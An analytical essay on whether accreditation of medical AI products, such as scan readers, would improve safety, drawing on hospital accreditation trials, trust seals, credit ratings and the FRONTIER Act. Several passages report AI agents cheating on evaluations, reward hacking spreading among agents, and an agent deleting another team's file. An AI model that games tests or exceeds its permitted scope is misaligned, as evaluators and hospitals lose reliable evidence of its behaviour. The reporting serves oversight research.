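Random assignment can show whether a programme causes an improvement, because better organisations cannot select themselves into it. *Effect of a multifaceted intervention to improve clinical quality of care* (King, Powell-Jackson and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial of SafeCare in 237 private and church-run clinics and hospitals in Tanzania. SafeCare scores a facility on 170 standards, certifies it at one of five levels, and then offers an improvement plan, training, mentoring visits and access to loans. The researchers assigned 118 facilities to the full programme and gave the other 119 only an assessment.

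To measure the quality of care after about two years, the researchers watched staff treat patients and recorded whether the staff took the right precautions against infection. They also sent fieldworkers to pose as patients, with rehearsed symptoms of conditions such as asthma and tuberculosis.

| Measure | Full programme | Assessment only | Difference in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
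| Average score on SafeCare's standards | 55.2% | 50.8% | 4.4 (0.9 to 7.7) |
| Correct precautions against infection | 56.9% | 54.7% | 2.2 (−0.2 to 4.7) |
| Correct treatment of undercover patients | 27.0% | 29.2% | −2.8 (−8.6 to 3.1) |

The programme raised the score its own assessors gave, but the researchers found no clear improvement in care. In a further analysis, adjusted for patients' age and sex and the type of infection risk, the gain in precautions was 2.3 points, which was small and only just statistically significant.

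Facilities in the trial received about three of the five planned mentoring visits, and only two obtained loans, so the trial tested a weak version of the programme. The comparison group was also under pressure to improve, because the government was inspecting nearly all facilities and threatening to close poor ones. A stronger programme might have worked, although this one already cost about $8,000 per facility. A randomised trial in South Africa and a controlled study in Zambia, both cited by King and colleagues, had similar results. Accreditation raised hospitals' scores on its own standards but did little for other measures of quality.

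Across all the facilities in the study, those at higher SafeCare levels were somewhat more likely to treat the undercover patients correctly, but no better at preventing infection. The certificate therefore gave some indication of which clinics were good, even though helping a clinic raise its score did not improve its care. A similar certificate could help hospitals choose an AI product, but a government that expected developers' products to improve as their scores rose could be disappointed.

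### What the reviews add

Reviews of the research appear more favourable to accreditation than these studies. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* (2021) covers 24 studies of patients' clinical outcomes. Fifteen reported a positive effect, five reported none, and no study found accreditation harmful overall. Pellegrini cites a count in which 79% of 170 studies with statistical analyses were favourable to accreditation.

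A count of studies gives a simple comparison of hospitals the same weight as a randomised trial. Journals may also be more likely to publish positive results. According to the 2021 review, the favourable findings on mortality come from only two schemes, those of the Joint Commission and Denmark. The review also appeared before the unfavourable results from Mexico. The reviews are good evidence that accreditation often accompanies better results, but they cannot show how often it causes them.

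### Online trust seals and adverse selection

Accreditation can also accompany worse results. In the early 2000s, many websites displayed seals from private certifiers to show that visitors could trust them with personal data. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) checked about half a million popular sites against data from SiteAdvisor, a company on whose advisory board he served. SiteAdvisor's software gave each site a new email address and counted the junk mail that arrived there. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware.

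Of the sites certified by TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, 5.4% were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 2.5% of sites it had not certified. The gap remained when Edelman adjusted for popularity and when he looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms. TRUSTe relied largely on what applicants said about themselves, and the sites it certified paid it up to $7,999 a year. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a site to change anything.

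TRUSTe (2006) disputed an earlier version of the findings. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. These figures are some evidence that TRUSTe's review had an effect, but not that certified sites were safer than others. A fairer objection is that the seal covered privacy practices, whereas SiteAdvisor tested for junk mail and harmful software, though people who saw the seal were unlikely to know the difference.

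BBBOnLine, a stricter certifier that examined applicants in more detail, did better. Only 3 of its 287 certified sites (1%) were untrustworthy. At the rate for other sites, about seven would have been untrustworthy, so the difference could be due to chance. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applicants and later closed the programme to new ones.

Edelman attributes TRUSTe's results to adverse selection, in which an offer attracts the people it suits least. Careless companies may want a seal more than careful ones do, because they have fewer other ways to reassure customers. If the certifier cannot tell the two apart, the seal becomes a sign of carelessness. For a seal to be informative, the certifier must award it to a larger share of careful companies than of careless ones.

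In a hypothetical market, 80 developers of scan readers are careful and 20 are careless. Applying for accreditation costs $50,000. Seventy of the careful developers already have good results from hospital trials, so a certificate would bring each of them only $30,000 in extra profit. The other ten are new and unknown, and each would gain more than $50,000. The careless developers have no good results to show, so each would gain $100,000. As a result, 10 careful and 20 careless developers apply.

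All 100 developers apply under an accredited-only rule, because a developer without a certificate loses its customers. The table assumes that the accreditor always approves careful developers.

| Scheme | Careless applicants refused | Careful developers approved | Careless developers approved | Careless share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | None | 10 | 20 | 67% |
| Voluntary | 18 of 20 | 10 | 2 | 17% |
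| Compulsory | None | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| Compulsory | 18 of 20 | 80 | 2 | 2% |

Under a voluntary scheme, even an accreditor that caught 90% of careless applicants would produce a list only slightly better than the market as a whole, where 20% of developers are careless. A mandate solves this problem by making careful developers apply too, which is a real argument for an accredited-only rule. But the list is useful only if the accreditor can find faults. Medicare accreditors missed 87% of serious deficiencies in 2019. If an AI accreditor missed careless developers at the same rate, about 18% of the developers on its list would still be careless.

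### Why accreditation and results can part

Many standards concern documents and procedures, which are easier to check than results. A clinic can have a hand-washing policy that its staff ignore. In the Tanzanian trial, staff in the programme's facilities cleaned their hands properly in only 8.6% of the situations that called for it. An AI developer could have a testing procedure, a risk register and a safety officer, and still sell a scan reader that misses tumours.

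Organisations also prepare for the examination. The survey-week results suggest that hospitals behave differently while surveyors are present, and Danish hospitals improved more slowly once the survey was over. Surveying hospitals without warning may not solve this problem. *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety* (2026) describes a Danish trial in which unannounced surveys were no better than announced ones at detecting problems. Australia has nevertheless made short-notice assessments compulsory for its hospitals. AI developers can also prepare, by tuning a product to the tests used to accredit it.

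Organizations choose whether to seek accreditation, which can bias a comparison in either direction. Well-funded hospitals may be more likely to seek it, which would make accreditation look more effective than it is, while careless websites may be more likely to seek seals, which would make certification look harmful even if it improves the sites a little. A comparison of accredited and unaccredited AI systems would have the same weakness unless researchers knew why each developer had applied.

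Buyers learn little from a certificate that nearly every applicant gets. If 100 scan readers miss 10% of tumours on average and the accreditor rejects only the worst, which misses 40%, the remaining 99 still miss 9.7% on average. Buyers can learn more from grades than from a simple pass. When Falstie-Jensen regrouped the Danish hospitals under stricter rules from 2012, two of them failed. Compared with patients at partially accredited hospitals, patients at those two had about half the odds of receiving recommended care and 18% higher odds of death.

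Finally, accreditation takes effort that might have done more good elsewhere, as the Danish staff complained. It may also add little where other pressures already improve quality. Lam and colleagues suggest that competition, malpractice suits and insurers push all American hospitals to improve, accredited or not. These pressures are probably weaker for AI systems, because buyers find their faults harder to see, so good accreditation could make more difference there than in hospitals.

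### What an AI accreditor would have to publish

Medicare's secrecy about survey reports makes it hard for outsiders to test whether the surveys predict anything. To let researchers test the link for scan readers, an accreditor would have to publish:

- every decision, including refusals, withdrawn applications and revoked approvals, with the date and the version examined;
- each system's score on each standard, not just whether it passed;
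- the outcomes that approval is supposed to improve, named before the scheme begins, such as missed tumours and false alarms per 1,000 scans;
- results from hospitals that use the systems, collected in the same way for each product;
- what the developer changed in response to the examination.

Accreditation scores matter most under an accredited-only rule, because every system in lawful use will have passed, leaving researchers no unaccredited systems to compare them with. Researchers could still check whether systems with higher scores miss fewer tumours. If higher-scoring systems don't, the accreditor is measuring the wrong things.

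The accreditor could not supply all of this alone, because hospitals would have to report missed tumours, many of which are discovered only months later. If unaccredited systems miss 10% of tumours and accredited ones miss 8%, researchers would need about 3,200 confirmed tumours in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 5 scans in 1,000 show a tumour, that means about 640,000 scans per group, and more if results vary widely between products or hospitals.

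Even perfect records would leave the problem of selection. A legislature could reduce it by introducing the rule in stages and choosing at random which hospitals start first. Denmark did something similar when it extended accreditation to family doctors. *Accreditation in general practice in Denmark* (Andersen, Pedersen and colleagues, 2017) describes a trial that randomly assigned 1,252 practices to accreditation in either 2016 or 2018. For two years, the later group could serve as a comparison group without accreditation. Doing the same for an AI rule would add little cost, but the legislature would have to plan it before the rule took effect, because no comparison group remains once every hospital must buy from the list.

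## Whether a certificate stays true of a changing AI system

An accreditor examines an AI system on a particular day. A year later, the hospital that bought it may be running a newer version, with different settings, on patients unlike those in the test. Medicare accreditors can leave up to three years between surveys, which may be tolerable for a building or a nursing department, but AI changes faster. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security company, lists five models that Google DeepMind and OpenAI released between 10 and 18 November 2026.

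A certificate can therefore be accurate when the system is tested but misleading for most of the time it is in force. To stay accurate, it has to specify the version and use it covers, and someone has to retest the system after important changes. This looks feasible for narrow products, such as software that reads medical scans. It is much harder for products built on general-purpose models, and most published methods for examining whole AI systems are still proposals.

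### What the accreditor approves

An accreditor could approve a model, a product that contains it, the company that makes the product or the hospital that uses it. A hospital would learn something different about a scan reader from each approval, and each approval would go out of date for different reasons.

| Object of approval | What a hospital learns | What puts the approval out of date |
|---|---|---|
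| A model version | How often this exact version missed tumours in the test | Any change to the model |
| A system built on a model | How the model performs with the supplier's software, settings and display | A new model, setting or connection to other software |
| A developer's procedures | Whether the developer tests its products and follows up faults | Staff cuts, new managers, or procedures that employees stop following |
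| A deployer's governance | Whether a hospital chooses and monitors its AI systems carefully | The same kinds of change, but at the hospital |

The approvals that reveal the most about a product also expire the soonest. An approval based on testing one version gives the hospital an error rate, but strictly speaking it lapses with the next update. An approval of the developer's procedures could reasonably last a year or more, but it gives no error rate. Ball's plan to certify whole companies would give up the error rate in exchange for a longer-lasting approval.

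### The Joint Commission's AI certification

In June 2026 the Joint Commission launched Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare, a voluntary certification that examines the deployer. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*, the standards cover five areas: governance; data management; risk and bias reduction; performance monitoring and validation; and transparency, education and training. An organisation can apply without holding the Commission's ordinary accreditation.

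The certification does not validate or certify individual products. It also does not evaluate "appropriate use cases", as the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman notes, so it does not determine whether a hospital should use AI for a given task.

Hackensack Meridian Health, the largest health network in New Jersey, was the first to earn the certificate. Hughes (2026), in *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission’s responsible health AI certification*, reports that the network had been refining its AI governance for years. The network's own announcement lists what the Commission evaluated, including safeguards for patients' data, staff training, and processes for monitoring whether AI tools work safely, but gives no error rate for any tool.

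Suppose a second hospital sees this certificate and buys the scan reader that Hackensack uses. It would still not know:

- how often the scan reader misses tumours, or whether a rival product misses fewer;
- whether the product works on the older scanners in its own radiology department;
- whether the current version performs as well as the one Hackensack evaluated;
- whether anyone outside the developer has tested the product.

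Hackensack could not answer these questions from the certificate either, although it might from the monitoring that the certificate requires. That monitoring is the best argument for examining deployers. The certification grew out of guidance that the Commission wrote in 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, as the guidance is titled, warns that updates and shifts in the incoming data can change a tool's performance. It advises hospitals to arrange for suppliers to tell them about updates that might call for an unplanned check. A hospital that does this has some protection against a faulty update that no one could have foreseen when the product was certified.

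The amount of protection depends on choices the Commission leaves to the hospital. Commission officials told Healthcare Dive that hospitals need some kind of register of their AI products and must track changes to them, but each hospital decides which products its governance process covers. Asked about AI in laundry machines, one official said it was up to the hospital, though he would leave them out himself. The officials wanted standards that a small rural clinic could meet, which is sensible for a voluntary scheme. A law that relied on the certificate would have to specify which products the process must cover, because otherwise one certified hospital might monitor its scheduling software while another did not.

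Examining governance also assumes that good processes produce good systems. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed a method that examines both an organisation's processes and the results its AI produces. They say they did not try to establish that better processes cause better results, which would take long studies across several fields. Hospital accreditation gives little reason to assume this link, since programmes have raised scores on their own standards without clearly improving care.

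Radiology departments will soon have a more specialised scheme. *ACR launches world's 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities* (Jeffries, 2026) reports that the American College of Radiology will evaluate how facilities govern, deploy and monitor AI, starting with ten pilot sites in 2027. This scheme too accredits the facility, but it could produce useful evidence about products if the College collected error rates from the sites and published them by product and version.

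### Passing the test without the ability

A product can pass a test that a competent certifier runs honestly and still lack the ability the test is meant to measure. The clearest example comes from health-record software. American doctors had to buy certified software to collect certain federal payments. In May 2017 the Department of Justice announced that eClinicalWorks, a large supplier of such software, and several of its executives and employees would pay $155 million to settle claims that the company had obtained its certificate by deception.

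Certification required, among other things, that the software could use standard drug codes, so that a pharmacy's computer would identify a prescription correctly. A compliant program would retrieve the code for any drug from a complete database. The government alleged that eClinicalWorks instead wrote into its program only the 16 codes it knew the certifier would test. The software passed the test. The government also alleged that the software did not reliably record orders for diagnostic imaging or check for dangerous drug combinations. The settlement resolved these allegations without a finding of liability.

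The certificate was false for nearly every drug except the 16. Test items that weren't disclosed in advance would have exposed the trick at once. If the full database held 5,000 drugs, the program would have had a 0.3% chance of handling a drug the certifier picked at random. The case instead began with a whistleblower, a software technician who was installing the product for New York City's government.

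An AI system can learn a shortcut that nobody deliberately wrote. If most of the scans showing tumours in a test came from one cancer centre, the system could score well by recognising that centre's scanner. The developer might not know this was happening, so asking about its methods would not help.

AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision, can also find shortcuts during the test itself. NIST, the US standards agency, describes "solution contamination", in which an agent solves a test task by obtaining information it would not have in a realistic setting. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, counted an agent as cheating if it went outside the permitted scope of a test or broke an explicit rule. All five frontier models cheated in its hacking tests, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.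 When asked afterwards, the models called the behaviour wrong less than half the time.

An accreditor therefore has to read the record of how an agent passed, as well as the score. Such records can run to many thousands of steps, so NIST and AISI both used software to search theirs. NIST's reviewers then confirmed by hand each case they reported. But AISI treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because its software may miss some cases. An accreditor using the same method could certify a score that the agent had not earned.

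### Updates and changed settings

A product's behaviour can change while its name and version number stay the same. Suppose a scan reader gives each scan a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and flags everything above 30. In the accreditor's test it flags 92 of 100 tumours, along with 80 of 1,000 healthy scans. After a hospital's radiologists complain about false alarms, an administrator raises the cut-off to 50. On the same test, the software would now flag 84 of the tumours and 30 of the healthy scans. The miss rate has doubled from 8% to 16%, but a certificate that named only the version would still appear to apply.

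The supplier may also have to replace the model inside its product. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) describes how Belo, an Argentine financial technology company, had its access to the AI model Claude revoked by Anthropic without warning. This disrupted more than 60 accounts. A hospital supplier that lost its model this way would probably switch to another company's model within days, and its customers would then be using a system that no accreditor had seen.

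The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, makes the most detailed American attempt to deal with changes to AI systems. It defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a frontier model is deployed that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its examples are adding a feature, letting customers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data) and releasing its weights. The definition is partly circular, because a change counts only if it calls for an assessment. It also leaves unclear whether retraining a model counts if its features stay the same. The Commerce Department would have to write criteria within 180 days of enactment.

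A developer that substantially modified a model would have to publish a report on the modified version by the time it was deployed, including the results of any risk assessment. The modification would not automatically involve the IVO, but the department could order an extra assessment after a modification or a serious incident. Otherwise, the IVO would decide how often to report, but at least once every six months.

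Between regular reports, the IVO must file a supplemental report within seven days of determining that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. The seven days run from the IVO's own conclusion, not from the change. For example:

1. On 1 March a developer adds a feature to its model.
2. On 1 April the IVO concludes that the feature has invalidated its last report.
3. By 8 April it sends a supplemental report to the government and the developer.
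4. By 15 April the developer describes to the IVO what it will do.
5. By 22 April the IVO gives its opinion of that response.
6. By 29 April the government receives the developer's response and the IVO's opinion.

Customers could go on using the model throughout, unless the government issued an emergency order. They might not know about the problem, because the bill requires only the regular IVO reports to be published. The last favourable report could stay on the developer's website while the government held a newer one contradicting it. An accredited-only rule could not work that way, because a hospital would have to know whether its system was still approved on the day it used it.

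The bill treats modified models more strictly when it bans something. An emergency order against a model also applies to any model made by altering its weights, unless the order says otherwise. It makes sense to assume that a dangerous model is still dangerous after alteration until someone shows otherwise. But a legislature should not extend approvals in the same way, because altering a safe model may remove its safeguards.

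The six-month interval is easier to defend because IVOs assess a developer's safety plan and practices, not particular versions, and practices change more slowly than models.

### Use outside the tested context

A system can become unsafe without any change to its software. A hospital may buy a new scanner, start screening younger patients or connect its AI scan reader to a program that sets the order of the radiologists' work. If that program moves unflagged scans to the back of the queue, a scan with a tumour the AI missed may wait weeks for a radiologist who would previously have read it the same day.

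Recent experiments suggest that an agent's behaviour can change greatly when it works alongside others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Reward hacking here means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Agents that rarely cheated when they worked alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. The cheating carried over to a new problem with no teammates' work to copy, where 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had seen an empty record.

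An accreditor that tested one of these agents by itself could accurately report that it seldom cheated. A hospital would learn little from that result about how the same agent would behave in a team that handled referrals, scheduling and billing. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of agents cheated.

A certificate can limit this risk by stating the conditions of the test, such as the types of scanner, the patients, the connected software and whether the agent worked alone. The hospital would then be responsible for staying within them. But the more precisely an accreditor describes the conditions, the fewer hospitals meet them. A certificate for "adults, three named scanners, no connection to scheduling software" might exclude most of the product's customers.

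### How mature AI assessment is

AI auditors are still developing methods for examining a system in its surroundings. Davis and her co-authors searched 4,259 documents for AI audits that looked at how a system's parts work together, or how the system works with its users and other software, and found 58. Of these, 38 proposed or described an approach instead of applying an existing one, and only two produced a standard or certification.

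These figures somewhat understate the present state of the field because the searches took place in November 2024 and the review excluded standards from two major standards bodies. Methods may well have improved since, but the documents do not suggest that the field is close to agreement. They assessed 33 different qualities, and fewer than half used the word "auditor". Most described several people sharing the work, often without identifying who was responsible for the result.

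Auditors also tend to measure the model but report on the system. In the review's example, an audit of AI that classifies skin cancers claimed to cover systems but measured only properties of the models, such as how many cancers they detected. The review contrasts this with aviation, where auditors test the whole system for system-level faults. The 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, involved both control software that Boeing had changed without adequate review and pilots who had no training for the resulting errors. Testing the software alone would not have revealed the gap in the pilots' training.

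Researchers have tried fuller methods only in small trials. Kim and colleagues applied theirs to a company's tool for tagging documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts. They found problems specific to each system, which is encouraging. But because the method's designers applied it themselves, and only twice, the trials cannot show whether other examiners would find the same problems, and an accreditor needs that consistency before it refuses anyone a certificate.

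Testing models is more advanced. Gray Swan runs each new release through private tests, including one that measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

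| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Approving a developer is not enough to vouch for its products, because models from the same developer can behave very differently. Among Google's models, Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon. Hydrogen and Neon belong to the same generation and came out six days apart, yet one cheated more than twice as often as the other. If a supplier switched its product from Neon to Flash, perhaps to save money, a certificate for Google's procedures would not change.

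A buyer who knew only a model's developer would still choose better than one who guessed, because OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models that cheated least. But these tests cover one kind of misbehaviour in general-purpose agents, and a low score does not show whether a model can read a chest scan.

### Keeping a certificate current

Defenders of accreditation can accept most of this and answer that the certificate should change with the system. They would limit each certificate to a stated version and configuration, and require automatic tests of every update and a full review after a serious incident. With Saparning's revocable digital certificates, hospitals would learn of each change in approval immediately.

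An accreditor can test an update by running the old and new versions on the same cases. Suppose it has 400 scans with confirmed tumours. The approved version misses 32 (8%) and the update misses 48 (12%). If the two results came from different sets of scans, chance could explain the gap. But with the same scans, the accreditor can see that the update missed 24 tumours that the old version found, and found only 8 that the old version missed. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

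Each update should be compared with the version that the accreditor fully examined. Suppose a law requires a new review only if an update raises the miss rate by more than one percentage point over the previous version. A developer could release eight updates that each raised it by half a point. None would trigger a review, but together they would raise a miss rate of 8% to 12%.

The cost of keeping a certificate current depends mainly on how many updates need a full examination. If a scan reader's developer releases an update every month and each examination costs $300,000, examining every update would cost $3.6 million a year. If each examination takes six weeks, the next update would also come out before the accreditor had finished examining the last. A cheaper scheme would run automatic tests on every update for $10,000 each and hold two full examinations a year, which would cost $720,000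 in total. The developer of a product used in hundreds of hospitals could afford that, but the saving relies on the automatic tests to identify the updates that need a closer look.

Developers could reduce the cost further by agreeing on changes with the accreditor in advance. A 2022 amendment to American medical-device law lets the Food and Drug Administration approve a manufacturer's plan for future changes, and changes that follow the plan do not need a new application. An accreditor could approve routine retraining in the same way, with limits on how much error rates may change. Urgent security fixes need a separate exception, so that a hospital does not have to keep using a version that attackers can break into while it waits for the repaired one to be approved.

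Incident reports are a weaker safeguard than they appear, because a single hospital can seldom detect a gradual decline. If a hospital reads 20,000 scans a year and 5 in 1,000 show a tumour, it sees 100 tumours a year. If an update raises the miss rate from 8% to 12%, the hospital misses four more a year, which its staff could easily put down to chance. Across 500 such hospitals, 2,000 more tumours would be missed each year, and the pattern would be plain to anyone who had all the records. The Joint Commission's guidance encourages hospitals to report AI-related safety events confidentially to an independent organisation. Such reports can protect the hospital's identity and still identify the product and version, which an accreditor would need to act on them.

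The tracker shows that at least some testing of general-purpose models can keep up with releases. Gray Swan launched it on 1 December 2026 with results for Gemini 4 Neon, which was then 13 days old. But thousands of businesses can adopt a model in two weeks, and the coverage was uneven, with 16 results for GPT-6.2 Astra and 8 for Neon. Testing the products that suppliers build on these models would take longer, since each product has its own settings, data and users.

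A strict rule would therefore keep deployers on older versions while accreditors reviewed the new ones. For a scan reader, a delay of a few weeks would probably do little harm, because most updates bring small improvements and the approved version still works. But a hospital can wait only if the old version remains available. When a product runs on the developer's servers, the developer can replace it overnight, and the hospital would have to stop using it or break the law. An accredited-only rule would have to make developers keep each approved version running until its successor had passed. A supplier whose product relies on another company's model could promise that only if that company had promised to keep the model running too.

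## What compulsory accreditation does to the market

A mandate brings careful developers onto the accredited list, which a voluntary seal may fail to do. In a voluntary scheme, an accreditor sells information, and developers stop paying once buyers stop believing it. A mandate lets the accreditor also sell permission to supply hospitals, which keeps its value even if no hospital trusts the certificate.

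Suppose a developer makes $10 million a year in profit from selling scan readers to hospitals. If a voluntary certificate would raise that by 5%, the developer should pay at most $500,000 a year for it, and nothing if hospitals lose faith in the accreditor. Under an accredited-only rule, a developer without approval would lose the whole $10 million. So it would pay even an accreditor that hospitals thought incompetent, as long as the government still recognised that accreditor.

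American financial regulators gave credit-rating agencies this kind of power over several decades, and have had great difficulty taking it back.

### Ratings as a licence

A credit rating is a private agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. John Moody began rating railroad bonds in 1909. Bank regulators started writing ratings into their rules in the 1930s, and in 1936 they barred banks from buying bonds that the agencies considered speculative. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, created a category of nationally recognised agencies, and other rules came to depend on their ratings. Money-market funds, for example, had to keep nearly all their money in highly rated short-term debt.

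Partnoy (1999), in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?*, called the result a "regulatory license". His argument runs as follows:

1. A rule lets certain investors hold only bonds with a high enough rating.
2. A borrower that wants those investors' money has to get the rating from a recognised agency.
3. The agency can charge for that access even if its rating tells investors nothing new.
4. Because few agencies have recognition, an agency with poor ratings loses little business.

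The argument explains why rating agencies became richer from the mid-1970s even though their ratings often changed only after bad news was public. In October 1998, when the quality of most bonds fell sharply, most ratings stayed the same. Thomas McGuire, a senior executive at Moody's, told an SEC conference in 1995 that regulators' use of ratings was causing a "chronic sickness" in his business.

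The evidence that ratings lost their value is less clear. Highly rated bonds do default less often. Between 1900 and 1943, 10% of the debt in Moody's top grade defaulted, compared with over 40% in a much lower grade. Regulators relied little on ratings for most of that period, so these figures are not evidence of the rules' later effects. Rating agencies still cite a similar pattern. Partnoy (2017), in *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?*, replies that anyone who follows market prices and the news could produce ratings that correlate with defaults. This is a fair point about what ratings add for professional investors, though a small town's pension fund might still find a simple grade useful.

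Rules based on ratings can also distort buyers' choices. If two bonds have the same top rating but one pays 5.0% interest and the other 5.5%, the market probably considers the second one riskier. A fund manager whose rules mention only the rating has a reason to buy the second bond for its higher interest. A hospital that must buy from a list of accredited AI systems for reading scans could choose the cheapest, and developers would then have little reason to spend more on safety than accreditation requires.

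### The 2008 failures and rival explanations

Before the financial crisis of 2007–08, the agencies gave very high ratings to risky investments based on home loans. When the housing market collapsed, so did those investments. The government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, quoted by Partnoy, called the agencies "key enablers of the financial meltdown". It found that investors often relied on ratings blindly and that rules required some of them to use ratings. White likewise argues in *The Credit Rating Agencies* (2010) that regulation put three agencies at the centre of the bond market, which virtually guaranteed that their mistakes would do serious damage.

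Other scholars put more weight on who paid the agencies. A borrower usually chose and paid the agency that rated its bonds, so agencies depended on fees from those they judged, as accreditors do. Coffee (2011) explains in *Ratings Reform* that the remedy people favour depends on which explanation they accept. People who see agencies as failed gatekeepers want to make them liable for errors or stop borrowers from choosing them, while those who accept the licence argument want to remove ratings from the rules. Agencies began charging borrowers in the early 1970s, only a few years before the SEC created its list, so the history does not settle which explanation is right.

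Poor models were a separate problem. Banks pooled home loans and sold claims on the pool, then pooled some of those claims again into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). Even an honest agency would still have got a CDO's rating badly wrong if it assumed that the claims would fail independently. Suppose a CDO holds ten claims, each with a 10% chance of failing, and its safest slice loses money only if at least five fail. The chance of that is about 0.16% if the failures are independent, but 10%, roughly 60 times as high, if all ten fail together when house prices fall.

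The Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that investors can correct for ratings that are merely inflated, but not for ratings based on a flawed model of risk. If an agency rates everything two grades too high, investors can subtract two grades. If its model is flawed, they usually find out only in a crisis.

Poor models are probably the best explanation of why the CDO ratings were so wrong, and fees help explain why agencies did not look harder. The licence matters more for explaining how one agency's mistake spread to all the investors whose rules relied on its ratings. Partnoy does not treat these explanations as exclusive, and he had criticised the agencies' models of linked defaults before the crash.

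If AI accreditors examined 50 hospital products one at a time, they might approve all 50 without noticing that 40 depended on the same general-purpose model. A fault in that model could then make all 40 fail in the same week.

### Taking ratings out of the rules

In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act required federal agencies to replace references to credit ratings in their regulations with appropriate substitutes. Bank regulators went furthest, and a bank must now satisfy itself that a bond's issuer has "an adequate capacity to meet financial commitments". It must research complex or large investments more thoroughly. It may consult ratings but must also consider and document other factors.

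Partnoy found that the change had little effect elsewhere. Congress did not amend state or international rules, and some federal regulations still mentioned ratings. Many institutions kept using ratings mechanically, as they had for more than three decades. A new SEC office examined the agencies every year and found repeated failures, but usually did not name the agency responsible. In 2017 Moody's and S&P still dominated the market and were together worth nearly $50 billion. Partnoy calls this persistence "stickiness" and warns other fields against handing similar power to private bodies.

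Making agencies more accountable may have had drawbacks too. Partnoy cites research by Valentin Dimitrov, Darius Palia and Leo Tang, who found that after the act agencies gave lower ratings and more false warnings, and that investors learned less from their downgrades. The researchers suggested that higher regulatory costs caused this, which Partnoy considers debatable. An AI accreditor that feared punishment for every missed fault could likewise refuse good products.

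A legislature can make an accredited-only rule easier to undo by giving it an expiry date, so that supporters have to justify it again after, say, five years. It could also plan an alternative from the start. One option, based on the bank rule, is to require a hospital to document why a scan reader suits its patients and let it use accreditation as part of the evidence. In 1999 Partnoy proposed replacing ratings with credit spreads, the extra interest that investors demand for holding a riskier bond. His preferred substitute would be harder to adapt to scan readers because no market puts a daily price on the risk that one will miss tumours.

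### How seldom accreditors revoke approval

Accreditation protects patients only if someone is willing to revoke it. In 2017 the Wall Street Journal compared the Joint Commission's decisions with government inspection reports from 2014 to 2016. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission rarely revokes accreditation from hospitals that put patients at risk*, about 350 Commission-accredited hospitals were violating Medicare requirements in 2014, and about a third of them later had further violations. The Commission revoked accreditation for 1% of the noncompliant hospitals, which would be three or four of the 350. Becker's ASC's *The Joint Commission rarely revokes accreditation* puts the share at less than 1%.

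More than 30 hospitals kept full accreditation despite violations that CMS thought had caused, or were likely to cause, serious injury or death. At Cooley Dickinson Hospital in Massachusetts, a pregnant woman died after the hospital failed to ensure treatment for her high blood pressure. Two babies died there within six weeks in late 2013 and early 2014, according to the Journal's account in KFF Health News' *Despite Serious Safety Issues, Hospital Watchdog Didn't Change Its Rating Of Facility* (2017). Medicare threatened to cut the hospital off, but the Commission left its status unchanged. Grassley (2017), then chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, complained about this in a letter to CMS.

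The Journal later found more than 100 psychiatric hospitals that kept full accreditation despite serious safety violations. KFF Health News' *Despite Safety Violations Linked To Deaths, Psychiatric Hospitals Remain Fully Accredited* reports that the Commission had denied full accreditation to, or revoked it from, fewer than 1% of the psychiatric hospitals it oversaw.

Mark Chassin, then the Commission's chief executive, replied that its job was to prevent incidents by helping hospitals improve, not to punish them. Cutting off a hospital's income can also hurt patients who have nowhere else to go. CMS itself expels fewer than ten accredited facilities in an average year, so rarely revoking accreditation does not prove that an accreditor is protecting its fees. The accreditor's inaction is more telling in cases where CMS did act. The Journal described three hospitals with severe safety problems.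 CMS had expelled two of them from Medicare, but the accreditor had not changed the status of any of the three.

Under a rule that takes effect in June 2027, when CMS expels a facility from Medicare for serious deficiencies, the accreditor must revoke its accreditation within five business days of receiving notice. CMS refused a commenter's request for ten days. The facility can return to Medicare only through the state agency, which oversees it until it shows that the problems are fixed and unlikely to recur. The state's findings are public, unlike most accreditors' surveys. CMS wanted state inspectors in charge because, in most of the expulsions, they had found the dangerous faults within 60 days of an accreditor's survey that had not reported them.

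This remedy relies on Medicare's state inspectors. Without public examiners, a government could send a failed AI system only to another private accreditor.

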